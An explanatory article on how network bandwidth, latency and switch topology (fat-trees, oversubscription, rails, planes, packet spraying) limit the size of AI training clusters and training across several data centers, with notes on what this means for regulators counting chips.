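# Network limits on AI cluster size and training across several data centers

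## How a training run uses a network

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the arithmetic; the term here includes other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs). The GPUs exchange partial results throughout, so the network between them partly determines how many can work on one model and how far apart they can be. Power, cooling and space at a single site are also running short, which is one reason AI developers are exploring training across several data centers, according to *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026).

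A developer needs many GPUs to hold the model in memory and to finish training in time, and finishing in time takes far more of them. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates both numbers for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for 15.6 trillion tokens. The weights, and the records that training keeps for each of them, would fit in the memory of 102 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Finishing in 60 days, with each chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would take about 18,500. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

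### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, and each step ends with one update of the weights. In the simplest arrangement the whole model fits on one GPU, and several GPUs each hold a full working copy, or replica. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, divide the step into four phases:

1. In the forward pass, a replica runs a small batch of text through the model layer by layer and predicts each next token.
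2. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer back to the first and computes a gradient for every weight. The gradient is a number that gives how the error would change if that weight moved.
3. The replica repeats both passes on further small batches and adds up the gradients, because its memory cannot hold the full batch at once. A full batch is commonly one to ten million tokens.
4. The weights change, and the next step begins.

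The replicas exchange data over the network just before the fourth phase. Each replica has processed different text and therefore holds different gradients. If each one updated from its own gradients alone, their weights would diverge. So they run an all-reduce, which gives every participant the sum of the values they all held. If four GPUs hold gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for some weight, all four finish with 10. They then make the same update, which keeps their weights identical. In synchronous training, every replica must complete this exchange before any of them takes the next step.

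In each update, the GPUs combine one gradient per weight, so the amount of data grows with the size of the model. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 128 million weights, trained on eight GPUs. At two bytes per gradient, each update involves an all-reduce over 256 megabytes (MB). For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, the total at the same precision is 810 gigabytes (GB), which the GPUs of each replica divide among themselves.

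The simplest way to carry out an all-reduce is for every GPU to send all its data to every other GPU, so with four GPUs each sends three full copies. A ring all-reduce sends less data. Each GPU splits its data into four chunks. In each round, it passes one chunk to the neighbor on its right and adds the chunk arriving from the left to its own. After three rounds, each GPU holds the finished sum for one chunk, and three more rounds pass the finished chunks to all the GPUs. Each GPU has then sent 1.5 times its data instead of three times. For *n* GPUs the figure is 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is always less than two.

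The number of rounds in a ring still grows with the number of GPUs, *n*, as 2(*n* − 1). A tree, in which sums flow up through a hierarchy of GPUs and the result flows back down, needs only about 2 log₂ *n*. For 1,024 GPUs, the tree takes about 20 rounds and the ring takes 2,046. However, links near the top of the tree can become a bottleneck when the data is large.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. Latency is the delay before data arrives, however little of it there is. Network engineers usually quote bandwidth in bits and chip designers in bytes, so a 400 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) link carries 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Xu and colleagues combine the two quantities in a standard approximation:

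time ≈ rounds × latency per round + data sent ÷ bandwidth

Suppose four GPUs run a ring all-reduce over links of 50 GB/s, with a delay of 10 microseconds in each of the six rounds. For 256 MB of gradients, moving the data takes about 7.7 milliseconds and the delays add 0.06 milliseconds. For a 33 KB message, moving the data takes 1 microsecond and the delays add 60 microseconds. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly halve the time for the large exchange but barely change the time for the small one.

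### Four ways to divide the work

In *data parallelism*, each replica of the model trains on its own share of the text, and the replicas exchange gradients once per update. When a model is too big for one GPU, each replica is spread across a group of GPUs, so developers also have to split the model.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU consecutive layers of the model. A GPU sends its output, the activations, to the GPU that holds the next layers, and on the backward pass the gradients of those activations return the same way. The traffic is light and runs only between GPUs that hold adjacent layers. But a GPU cannot start until its input arrives, so late data leaves it idle. Developers split batches into smaller pieces to fill that idle time.

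*Tensor parallelism* divides the arithmetic inside each layer, so the GPUs must combine their partial results before the layer can finish. The standard form requires two all-reduces per layer on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, the forward pass requires a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues calculate that, for Llama 3.1, eight GPUs working on 8,192 tokens would each send 470 MB per all-reduce and would each need 235 GB/s to finish it in two milliseconds. Sequence parallelism, a closely related method, splits the text among the GPUs and produces similar traffic.

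*Expert parallelism* applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and a router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 picks eight of 256. The experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data travels to the chosen experts and back. Every GPU may need to send data to every other GPU, which is called an all-to-all exchange. The load is uneven because the router picks some experts more often than others.

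The volumes below are for Avesani and colleagues' GPT-2-sized example, so they can be compared directly. Each assumes eight GPUs using one method alone, twelve layers, ring all-reduces and one expert per token.

| Method | How often GPUs exchange data | Sent by each GPU per small batch | Tolerance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Four times per layer | About 4,200 MB | Lowest |
| Expert | Four times per layer | About 2,100 MB | Low |
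| Data | Once per update | About 220 MB | Highest |
| Pipeline | Once each way per boundary between stages | About 100 MB | Moderate |

The order by volume is the same at a realistic scale. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the traffic of a two-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at Huawei. Tensor parallelism accounted for 52.9 percent of the traffic, sequence parallelism for 44.1 percent, expert parallelism for 1.5 percent, data parallelism for 1.3 percent and pipeline parallelism for 0.1 percent. Data parallelism had the largest single messages, at 712 MB, but there were only 64 of them, compared with 4,992 for tensor parallelism.

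However, an exchange's share of traffic is a poor guide to how much time is lost to it. According to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), expert exchanges can take up to 60 percent of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3 without optimization. The experts in these models are spread over several servers, and bandwidth between servers is about a tenth of bandwidth within one. There is also little computation per token to do during the exchanges.

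Communication slows training less when the GPUs can keep computing while data is in transit. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how much of this overlap occurs in training at Meta. Tensor exchanges are often fully exposed, meaning that the GPUs stand idle until the exchange finishes. Computation partly hides the expert and pipeline exchanges. Data-parallel exchanges are large but mostly well hidden, which makes them the natural candidates for the longest links.

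### Three networks

A GPU or server sends data into the network through a network interface card (NIC). The data then passes through switches, which receive it on one port and send it out another toward its destination. The number of ports on a switch is one limit on how many GPUs a network can connect.

Engineers distinguish networks by reach. A *scale-up* network joins GPUs within a server or rack so closely that they behave almost like one large processor. A *scale-out* network joins racks at one site. A *scale-across* network joins data centers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner* explains this newer term. The boundaries are loose. Xu and colleagues define scale-up by performance rather than by a fixed number of GPUs, and some Chinese operators extend scale-up networks across two or three racks because their individual chips are weaker.

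Bandwidth drops steeply from one network to the next. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) lists 450 GB/s for NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, in servers of eight GPUs, and 50 GB/s for the Ethernet between servers. Nvidia's later GB200 systems extend NVLink to 72 GPUs and raise its bandwidth to 900 GB/s. Latency also worsens with distance. Si and colleagues report that on Meta's network, the delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is seven times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings.

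Developers therefore put the most demanding traffic on the shortest links. Llama 3.1 is a typical example. The eight GPUs in each server shared the work of each layer by tensor parallelism, and sixteen of these groups formed a pipeline, so each replica used 128 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the project, lists 128 replicas for the largest configuration, or 16,384 GPUs in all. Only gradient traffic had to run between replicas. Some models divide less neatly. DeepSeek-V3's developers spread each group of 64 expert-parallel GPUs over eight servers, so its expert traffic had to use the slower network between servers.

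### Why the slowest transfer sets the pace

Avesani and colleagues timed GPT-2 training on a small cluster with one GPU per server and 10 Gb/s links. Each step took 930 milliseconds on one GPU and 1,240 milliseconds on four, with every GPU processing the same amount of text in both cases. The all-reduce accounted for 250 milliseconds of the four-GPU step.

If the four GPUs, A, B, C and D, exchange gradients in a ring and the link from C to D falls to half its speed, the whole ring soon slows to the speed of that link. D cannot add to a chunk and pass it on until the chunk has arrived, so A receives its next chunk late, and then B does. If no computation overlaps with the exchange, the all-reduce now takes about 500 milliseconds and the step takes about 1,490, which makes the step 20 percent longer for all four GPUs. Faster links elsewhere in the ring would not help. A slow GPU causes the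 same delay. If D took an extra 250 milliseconds over its computation, A, B and C would wait for it.

Larger training runs use more transfers per step, so each step is more likely to include a slow one. If each transfer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being slow, a step with four transfers includes a slow one about once in 2,500 steps, while a step with 100,000 transfers almost always does. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of the network behind OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, done largely for this reason, and reports on a job with 75,000 GPUs.

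Slow training often has causes other than the network. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined jobs that ran more than 10 percent slower than they should have. Slow computation wasted the most resources, and slow communication had little effect. Most steps in a slow job were delayed by a similar amount, which suggests lasting causes more than temporary faults. An operator who sees GPUs waiting in an all-reduce should find out why before buying a faster network.

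### Why rule-makers care about cluster size

Large training runs have so far needed many chips close together, which makes them visible. Llama 3.1 took more than 16,000 GPUs, and Tithi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 25,000 of an older type for 90 to 100 days. A site on that scale needs a large power supply, heavy cooling and an order for thousands of specialized chips, all of which are hard to hide and give a government something to count or inspect. Delay limits how wide a cluster can be, but this limit applies much more to tensor parallelism than to data parallelism, and Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs already joins several neighboring buildings. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the limit inherently binds frontier training to a single site.

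## Working out how many GPUs a network can join

A switch with 64 ports can join 64 GPUs by itself. To join more, engineers connect switches in layers, called tiers, and use some of the ports on each switch to reach the tier above. Those ports can't be used for GPUs, so the size of the network depends on how many ports each switch has and how the designer divides them.

A switch's *radix*, R, is the number of ports it has at a given link speed. An *endpoint* is one NIC port at the bottom of the network. In the simplest case, each GPU has one NIC with one port, so there are as many endpoints as GPUs. The formulas below also assume *full bisection bandwidth*, which means that for any split of the endpoints into two equal halves, each half can send to the other at full speed.

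### The formula

The usual layout is the fat-tree, or folded Clos network, which is based on a design by Charles Clos for telephone switches. *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) showed how to build one for a data center from identical, inexpensive switches. Its example joined 27,648 servers with 48-port switches for an estimated $8.64 million, compared with about $37 million for the conventional design, which used larger and more expensive switches toward the top of the network.

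In a two-tier network of switches with R ports each, every lower switch uses half its ports for endpoints and half for uplinks to the upper switches. The uplinks can carry everything the endpoints send, so no endpoint loses bandwidth when its data leaves the switch. Each of the R/2 uplinks goes to a different upper switch. Each upper switch connects to every lower switch through one port, so there can be R lower switches. Each lower switch has R/2 endpoints, so the network can join R²/2 endpoints in total.

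With three tiers, the middle switches need half their ports for uplinks, so each can reach only R/2 lower switches. That group, called a pod, holds R/2 × R/2 = R²/4 endpoints. A switch in the top tier has one port for each pod, so there can be R pods and R³/4 endpoints. Every further tier multiplies the total by R/2. For *n* tiers:

endpoints = 2(R/2)ⁿ

The number of switches follows from the number of ports in use. Each endpoint uses one port in the top tier and two in every tier below it, one facing down and one facing up. A network with *n* tiers therefore uses 2*n* − 1 ports per endpoint. Since each switch has R ports, a full network of N endpoints needs 3N/R switches with two tiers, 5N/R with three and 7N/R with four.

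Araujo and colleagues work through an example using switches that carry 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) through 64 ports of 800 Gb/s each. Each switch in the lowest tier connects 32 NICs. A pod has 32 of these switches, so it holds 1,024 NICs, and 64 pods hold 65,536. The network needs 5,120 switches: 2,048 in each of the lower two tiers and 1,024 at the top. The table extends the example to other numbers of tiers.

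| Tiers | Endpoints (64-port switches) | Switches per 1,000 endpoints | Links between switches, per endpoint | Switches on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 47 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 78 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,097,152 | 109 | 3 | 7 |

The formulas are exact only for a full network, and real designs need spare capacity and whole numbers of switches. For example, AMD's reference design for about 2,000 GPUs uses 51.2 Tb/s switches. With one 400 Gb/s NIC per GPU, each switch has 128 ports and the two-tier formula gives 48 switches. AMD estimates about 61, partly because it recommends 16 percent more capacity from the lower tier of switches up to the upper tier than down to the GPUs.

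Full bisection bandwidth does not guarantee full speed. A fat-tree has many equal paths between pods (576 in the 48-port example), and the full bandwidth is available only if traffic spreads evenly over them. When several large transfers take the same path, they slow each other down while other paths are idle.

### From 51.2 to 102.4 terabits per second

Doubling the radix multiplies the maximum number of GPUs by four in a two-tier network and by eight in a three-tier one, so the capacity of the switch chip matters a great deal to cluster builders. Broadcom launched its 51.2 Tb/s chip, Tomahawk 5, in August 2022. Broadcom (2026) began shipping the 102.4 Tb/s successor, Tomahawk 6, in production volume in March 2026. Cisco announced a chip of the same capacity in February, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026), and Marvell (2026)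 followed in June. In October, *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presented Meta's own 102.4 Tb/s switch, which has 128 ports of 800 Gb/s and comes in versions with Broadcom and Nvidia chips.

An operator can divide a chip's capacity into fewer fast ports or more slow ones. Each row below assumes full bisection bandwidth and one port per endpoint.

| Switch capacity | Ports and speed | Endpoints, two tiers | Endpoints, three tiers |
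|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tb/s | 64 × 800 Gb/s | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 128 × 400 Gb/s | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 256 × 200 Gb/s | 32,768 | 4,194,304 |
| 102.4 Tb/s | 64 × 1,600 Gb/s | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 102.4 Tb/s | 128 × 800 Gb/s | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 102.4 Tb/s | 512 × 200 Gb/s | 131,072 | 33,554,432 |

The first and fourth rows have the same maximum number of GPUs because doubling the speed of both the NICs and the switches doesn't change the radix. It does give each GPU more bandwidth.

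Suppose a developer wants to connect 100,000 GPUs at 800 Gb/s each. Three tiers of 51.2 Tb/s switches can join at most 65,536 GPUs, so the network would need a fourth tier and about 10,900 switches in total. If the developer used 102.4 Tb/s switches instead, the network would need only three tiers and about 3,900 switches. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* notes that US export controls cover switch chips as well as GPUs. By this arithmetic, restricting a developer to 51.2 Tb/s switches would make a cluster of this size more expensive to build, but not impossible.

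### What each tier costs

Each added tier requires two more switch ports and one more link per endpoint. Cano, Brinza and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* that going from three tiers to four takes 40 percent more switches and 50 percent more cables. Their cable figure counts only links between switches. If the link from each NIC is also counted, the number of cables rises by a third.

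Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *RailX* that a 51.2 Tb/s switch costs $40,000 and that an 800 Gb/s optical cable costs $2,000, including a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. At those prices, a three-tier network needs about $3,100 of switches and $6,000 of cables per GPU, which adds 22 percent to the price of a $3 million rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. Another tier would cost about $3,250 more per GPU, mostly for optical cables, or $325 million for 100,000 GPUs.

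**Power.** Lapukhov's *Routing for AI training (and inference) clusters* puts a 1.6 Tb/s optical module at 22 to 25 watts. That module has the capacity of two 800 Gb/s transceivers, so the two transceivers on an 800 Gb/s link together draw about the same power. With one link per GPU, each network tier adds 2.2 to 2.5 megawatts (MW) of optics for 100,000 GPUs, plus the power its switches draw. Lapukhov estimates that the whole network of a cluster that size draws 10 to 20 MW, approaching 15 percent of the cluster's total power.

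Where electricity is the tightest limit, using this power means running fewer GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150 MW data center with 83,000 GPUs. The planners divided the power budget by the power each GPU needs, including its share of the network, then capped the number of GPUs at what switch radix and floor space allow. At Meta's ratio of about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, the optics for one extra tier would use as much power as roughly 1,300 GPUs.

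**Delay.** Each added tier puts two more switches on the longest path. Araujo and colleagues found that a tiny message took 5.09 microseconds between NICs on the same lower switch and 6.54 microseconds when it crossed the upper tier. Bandwidth for large messages was about 770 Gb/s on both routes. A ring all-reduce among 1,024 GPUs takes 2,046 rounds, so the extra 1.45 microseconds per round would add about 3 milliseconds if every transfer crossed the upper tier.

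**Failures.** Optical transceivers fail more often than copper cables, and a large cluster has many of them. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes networks with hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, some of which malfunction from the start, for instance because construction dust has reached the connectors. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives planning assumptions of one permanent failure per 10 million hours of operation and one "flap", a brief loss of connection, per 300,000 hours. If every link is optical, the 65,536-endpoint network has 393,216 transceivers. If those rates apply to each transceiver, the network would have a permanent failure about once a day and a flap about every 46 minutes. A fourth tier would cut those intervals by a quarter.

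Adding a tier increases only some network faults, because it adds optics but no NICs. *SHIFT* (2025) reports figures from Alibaba in which the network caused 15.8 percent of all training failures. Optics accounted for 6.7 percentage points and NICs for the other 9.1.

A larger radix brings equally large savings. For 131,072 endpoints at 200 Gb/s, a network of 102.4 Tb/s switches needs 768 switches in two tiers, while a network of 51.2 Tb/s switches needs 2,560 in three tiers. The Next Platform reports this 3.3-fold difference from a Broadcom presentation. The three-tier network also needs 1.7 times as many transceivers in the switches and uses about twice the power. These are Broadcom's figures for its own product, but the switch and transceiver ratios follow from the port counts.

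### Oversubscription

The formulas so far give each lower or middle switch as many uplinks as downlinks. A designer can instead give switches more downlinks than uplinks, which is called *oversubscription*. This makes room for more endpoints but leaves less capacity toward the rest of the network. Al-Fares and colleagues explain that at a ratio of 5:1, some traffic patterns leave each server with only 20 percent of its bandwidth. Typical data centers in 2008 had ratios between 2.5:1 and 8:1.

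Meta oversubscribes the network it built for more than 100,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues give a ratio of 1:2.8 for traffic between zones of a building and between buildings. Meta's earlier Llama 3 network had a ratio of 1:7, and the company lowered it to give larger training runs more bandwidth between zones.

In the 64-port example, if each middle switch has 47 ports facing down and 17 facing up, instead of 32 each way, a pod grows from 1,024 endpoints to 47 × 32 = 1,504. The 64 pods then hold 96,256 endpoints, 47 percent more than before, while the number of switches rises by only 9 percent, from 5,120 to 5,600. But if all the GPUs in a pod send to other pods at once, each gets about 290 Gb/s instead of 800.

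| Middle-switch ports, down and up | Ratio | Endpoints, three tiers | Bandwidth per GPU when all send outside the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 1:1 | 65,536 | 800 Gb/s |
| 47 and 17 | About 2.8:1 | 96,256 | 290 Gb/s |
| 49 and 15 | About 3.3:1 | 100,352 | 245 Gb/s |
| 56 and 8 | 7:1 | 114,688 | 114 Gb/s |

The ceiling of 65,536 GPUs applies only at full bandwidth, so a developer with 51.2 Tb/s switches could join 100,000 GPUs in three tiers by accepting a ratio of about 3.3:1. Raising the ratio adds progressively fewer endpoints. Going from 2.8:1 to 7:1 adds 19 percent more endpoints but removes 60 percent of the remaining bandwidth between pods. No ratio at this tier can double the original count, because a middle switch has only 64 ports to divide between the tiers above and below it.

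How much the lost bandwidth slows training depends on what crosses between pods. Suppose an exchange of gradients takes one second at full bandwidth and 2.8 seconds at the lower rate. If the GPUs have three seconds of computation to do during the exchange, the step takes no longer. If they have only one second of computation, the step takes 1.8 seconds longer. A developer who keeps tensor and expert traffic inside a pod can therefore accept a ratio that would severely slow a run that spreads those exchanges across the cluster.

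Sources differ in whether they put uplink or downlink capacity first in these ratios. Meta's 1:2.8 and Al-Fares and colleagues' 5:1 both mean less capacity going up than down, while AMD's recommended 1:1.16 looks like Meta's ratio but means more capacity going up. Comparing two designs therefore requires knowing which number refers to the uplinks.

### Reading published figures

Broadcom's announcement of Tomahawk 6 quotes an analyst who credits the chip with a "128K-XPU network using only two switch tiers" (XPU means accelerator), but it does not give the link speed. The exact number is 131,072, which assumes one 200 Gb/s link per accelerator. Broadcom states that speed in its description of another version of the chip. At 800 Gb/s per port, two tiers join 8,192 endpoints, a sixteenth as many.

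A full two-tier network of 131,072 endpoints needs switches with 512 ports, since 512²/2 = 131,072. Dividing a switch's 102.4 Tb/s among 512 ports gives each port 200 Gb/s. An operator can still give all 131,072 accelerators 800 Gb/s each by building four such networks in parallel, called planes, and splitting each accelerator's bandwidth among them. This takes 3,072 switches, four times as many as a single plane.

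**GPUs and NICs.** The formulas count network ports, and the number of ports per GPU varies. Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 system provides 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta changed the design to give each GPU two 400 Gb/s NICs. Meta's 83,000 GPUs therefore have about 166,000 NICs. If both of a GPU's NICs joined the same network, that network could connect at most half as many GPUs as endpoints. Meta avoids this by putting each GPU's two NICs on separate planes.

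Some NICs do not carry training traffic between GPUs. Meta's servers also connect to a second network, at 200 Gb/s per GPU, for general purposes such as reaching storage. To estimate the number of GPUs from a count of NICs or switches, an inspector would need to know which network each one served and how many ports each GPU used.

The network design that Araujo and colleagues describe can join 131,072 GPUs, but the training jobs they report on used 50,000 and 75,000. The 131,072 figure is the topology's limit, so it doesn't show that anyone has bought that many GPUs or has the power to run them.

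A working cluster's GPU count can overstate how many GPUs its network joins at full bandwidth. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a production cluster of 24,000 Nvidia GPUs that consists of several smaller clusters, each with 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs and its own two-tier network at full bandwidth. Scheduling software manages them as a single cluster. The operator can allocate all 24,000 GPUs, but each full-bandwidth network joins only about an eighth to a sixth of them.

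## Joining more GPUs without adding switch tiers

A three-tier, full-bandwidth network of 51.2 Tb/s switches can connect at most 65,536 GPUs at 800 Gb/s each. A developer who needs more can add a fourth tier or accept oversubscription. Other designs avoid both by wiring the GPUs to the switches differently, by using switches that schedule traffic among themselves, or by linking chips directly. The figures below assume the same switches and 800 Gb/s per GPU unless another speed is given.

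### Rails

AMD describes two ways to wire a server that has eight GPUs with one NIC each. In a tree layout, all eight NICs connect to the same lower switch. In a rail layout, NIC 1 of every server connects to one switch, NIC 2 of every server connects to another, and so on. The switches that serve the same NIC number form a rail.

A rail layout puts more servers within one switch of each other. A 64-port lower switch with 32 ports facing down connects to all eight GPUs in each of four servers in a tree layout, but to one GPU in each of 32 servers in a rail layout. This suits gradient exchanges between replicas of the model. When tensor parallelism splits each layer across the GPUs in a server, GPU 1 in one replica holds the same part of the model as GPU 1 in another, so their gradients can travel along a single rail.

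Other traffic has to change rails. Suppose GPU 1 in server A has data for GPU 8 in server B. The data can take either of two routes:

- **Through the upper tier.** The data goes from GPU 1's NIC to a rail 1 switch, up to an upper switch, down to a rail 8 switch and on to GPU 8 in server B. It crosses three switches.
- **Through the server.** GPU 1 passes the data to GPU 8 in its own server over the scale-up network. That GPU's NIC sends it through a rail 8 switch to server B. It crosses one scale-out switch, provided both servers connect to the same one.

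A *rail-optimized* network offers both routes. It shortens many paths, but two tiers still join at most R²/2 endpoints because all the rails share one upper tier. A *rail-only* network has no links between rails, so it offers only the route through the server. In its simplest form, it has a single tier, and every switch port can connect to a GPU. With V GPUs per server, it joins R × V GPUs, or 64 × 8 = 512.

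Giving each of eight rails its own two-tier network raises the total to 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 endpoints. ServeTheHome reports an Nvidia example from the 2026 Hot Chips conference with about 8,000 GPUs at 1.6 Tb/s each on four rails. That GPU count matches four two-tier networks of 64-port switches, which have 2,048 endpoints each, or 8,192 in total.

Mixture-of-experts models are poorly suited to rail-only networks because most of their traffic crosses between rails. DeepSeek-V3 uses expert-parallel groups of 64 GPUs on eight servers, so each GPU exchanges data with 56 GPUs in other servers, only seven of which are on its own rail. If tokens were spread evenly, seven-eighths of the data leaving a server would first have to move to another GPU in that server.

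With 50 GB/s NICs, that adds about 44 GB/s of traffic in each direction to every GPU's scale-up link. A 450 GB/s NVLink connection has room for it, but tensor exchanges use the same link, and an extra transfer delays each message. The load can also be uneven. If position 8 holds the most popular experts and the sending servers do the relaying, rail 8 fills up while other rails have spare capacity.

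Larger scale-up networks ease the problem. A group of 64 GPUs fits inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, so its expert traffic need not use the rails. But Feng and colleagues estimate that the scale-up network accounts for about 30 percent of the rack's price, so a rail-only design saves on scale-out switches partly by relying on expensive hardware inside the rack.

AMD notes that a tree layout also limits how much of the cluster a fault affects. If a lower switch fails, a tree layout loses four whole servers, while a rail layout loses one GPU's connection in each of 32 servers. In the rail layout, a synchronous job that needs all eight GPUs in a server would have trouble in all 32.

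### Planes

Rails separate GPUs by their position in the server. Planes instead divide the bandwidth of every NIC, so each GPU connects to all of them. Araujo and colleagues work through an example with 51.2 Tb/s switches:

1. Each 800 Gb/s NIC becomes eight links of 100 Gb/s, and each link goes to a different plane.
2. At 100 Gb/s, a switch that had 64 ports has 512.
3. In each plane, a lower switch uses 256 ports for NICs and 256 for uplinks. Each upper switch connects to 512 lower switches.
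4. A plane therefore has 512 × 256 = 131,072 endpoints. Since every NIC has one link in every plane, the network joins 131,072 GPUs.

Each plane has 512 lower switches and 256 upper ones, so the eight planes need 6,144 switches. The real alternative at this size is a four-tier network. Per GPU, the two-tier planes need three-sevenths of the switches and half the optics of that network, or three-fifths of the switches and two-thirds of the optics of a three-tier one.

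Because the gain comes from the larger radix, doubling the number of planes quadruples the two-tier maximum, from 2,048 GPUs with one plane to 8,192 with two, 32,768 with four and 131,072 with eight. Oracle's *Introduction*, an account of its multi-plane network, incorrectly states that two planes support twice as many nodes as one. Adding a second plane at the same link speed gives each GPU more bandwidth but does not raise the maximum number of GPUs. The maximum rises only when the designer splits the NIC into slower links, which also matters for legal definitions based on link speed.

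Planes also shorten paths. The longest route crosses three switches instead of the seven in a four-tier network, and 256 GPUs share each set of lower switches instead of 32. A broken link between the tiers removes less of a lower switch's uplink capacity, about 0.4 percent instead of 3 percent. If one of a NIC's eight links breaks, the NIC loses an eighth of its bandwidth, whereas a GPU with a single link would lose its connection.

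The cabling is harder. The 131,072 GPUs have more than a million 100 Gb/s links to the lower switches and the same number between the tiers. Eight links leave each NIC through one connector but must reach eight different switches, and each switch connector must gather links from different NICs. Oracle rearranges the links with "shuffle" cables, which fan out at both ends. Nvidia rearranges them inside passive optical boxes.

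### Why planes need packet spraying

A network divides each transfer into packets. Most AI clusters on Ethernet send them with RoCE, a protocol that lets a NIC write directly into another machine's memory. RoCE is designed for packets that arrive nearly in order, so switches normally send all the packets of a transfer along one path. They choose the path by applying a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to the addresses in the packet.

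With eight planes, a transfer that follows a single path can use only 100 of the GPU's 800 Gb/s. Large transfers can also collide on one link, as in any fat-tree. Software can split a transfer into several connections, but the benefit is limited.

The alternative is to send successive packets along different paths, which engineers call packet spraying. The packets then arrive out of order, because some paths are busier than others. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) introduced a protocol for this, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia and released in May 2026. It runs in the NIC and works as follows:

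1. When a connection opens, the sending NIC picks a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, with an equal number on each plane. It rotates through the set, using a new path for each packet.
2. Every packet carries the memory address where its data belongs. The receiving NIC can write the data there at once, whatever the order of arrival.
3. A switch with a growing queue marks the packets passing through it. The receiver reports the mark, and the sender avoids that path for a while.
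4. If a switch has no room for a packet, it can cut off the data and forward only the header. The receiver then requests the missing data immediately.
5. If a packet disappears entirely, the sender treats the path as broken, replaces it and resends the packet on another. It later sends test packets to find out whether the old path works again.

The fourth step lets the sender distinguish a crowded destination from a broken link. Without it, congestion would lead MRC to abandon working paths.

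Switches usually recompute their routes after a failure, but by then MRC has already moved its packets, and the new routes disturb the balance it has reached. Araujo and colleagues therefore turned off route recomputation. Instead, the sender uses a standard called SRv6 to write the list of switches into each packet's address, and the switches follow fixed tables. An operator can then tell exactly which link a lost packet was using.

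In a test with 64 GPUs and 400 Gb/s NICs, RoCE with one connection generally reached only about half the maximum speed in a large ring all-reduce. RoCE was faster with sixteen connections, but still slower than one MRC connection spread over 256 paths. The MRC network had four planes and the RoCE network had one, so the test does not isolate the effect of the protocol. On a much larger cluster, with 42,000 GPUs exchanging data with their neighbors, each 800 Gb/s NIC sent up to 92 GB/s, or 92 percent of its maximum.

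OpenAI says it uses MRC on all of its largest GB200 supercomputers, including those at Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater sites. These may not all use eight planes, as in the example. Araujo and colleagues report jobs with 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs on a cluster with four planes of 200 Gb/s. With 51.2 Tb/s switches, the formula gives a maximum of 32,768 GPUs for a four-plane network at full bandwidth, so those jobs presumably used oversubscribed links or several connected networks. Araujo and colleagues also mention an extension of their routing scheme that forwards traffic between clusters.

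### Uneven planes and Meta's version

MRC spreads traffic equally across all the planes, so one slow plane can limit the whole transfer. If one of four planes loses half its capacity and a NIC still sends a quarter of its packets through each, the transfer runs at 50 percent of full speed. Sending packets in proportion to each plane's capacity would raise that to 87.5 percent.

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* makes this argument against spraying that ignores load. MRC avoids congested paths, but it replaces a bad path with another on the same plane. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that a plane with enough broken links would become the bottleneck, though they had not seen this in production. Ordinary single-path traffic on the same network could also make one plane slower than the rest.

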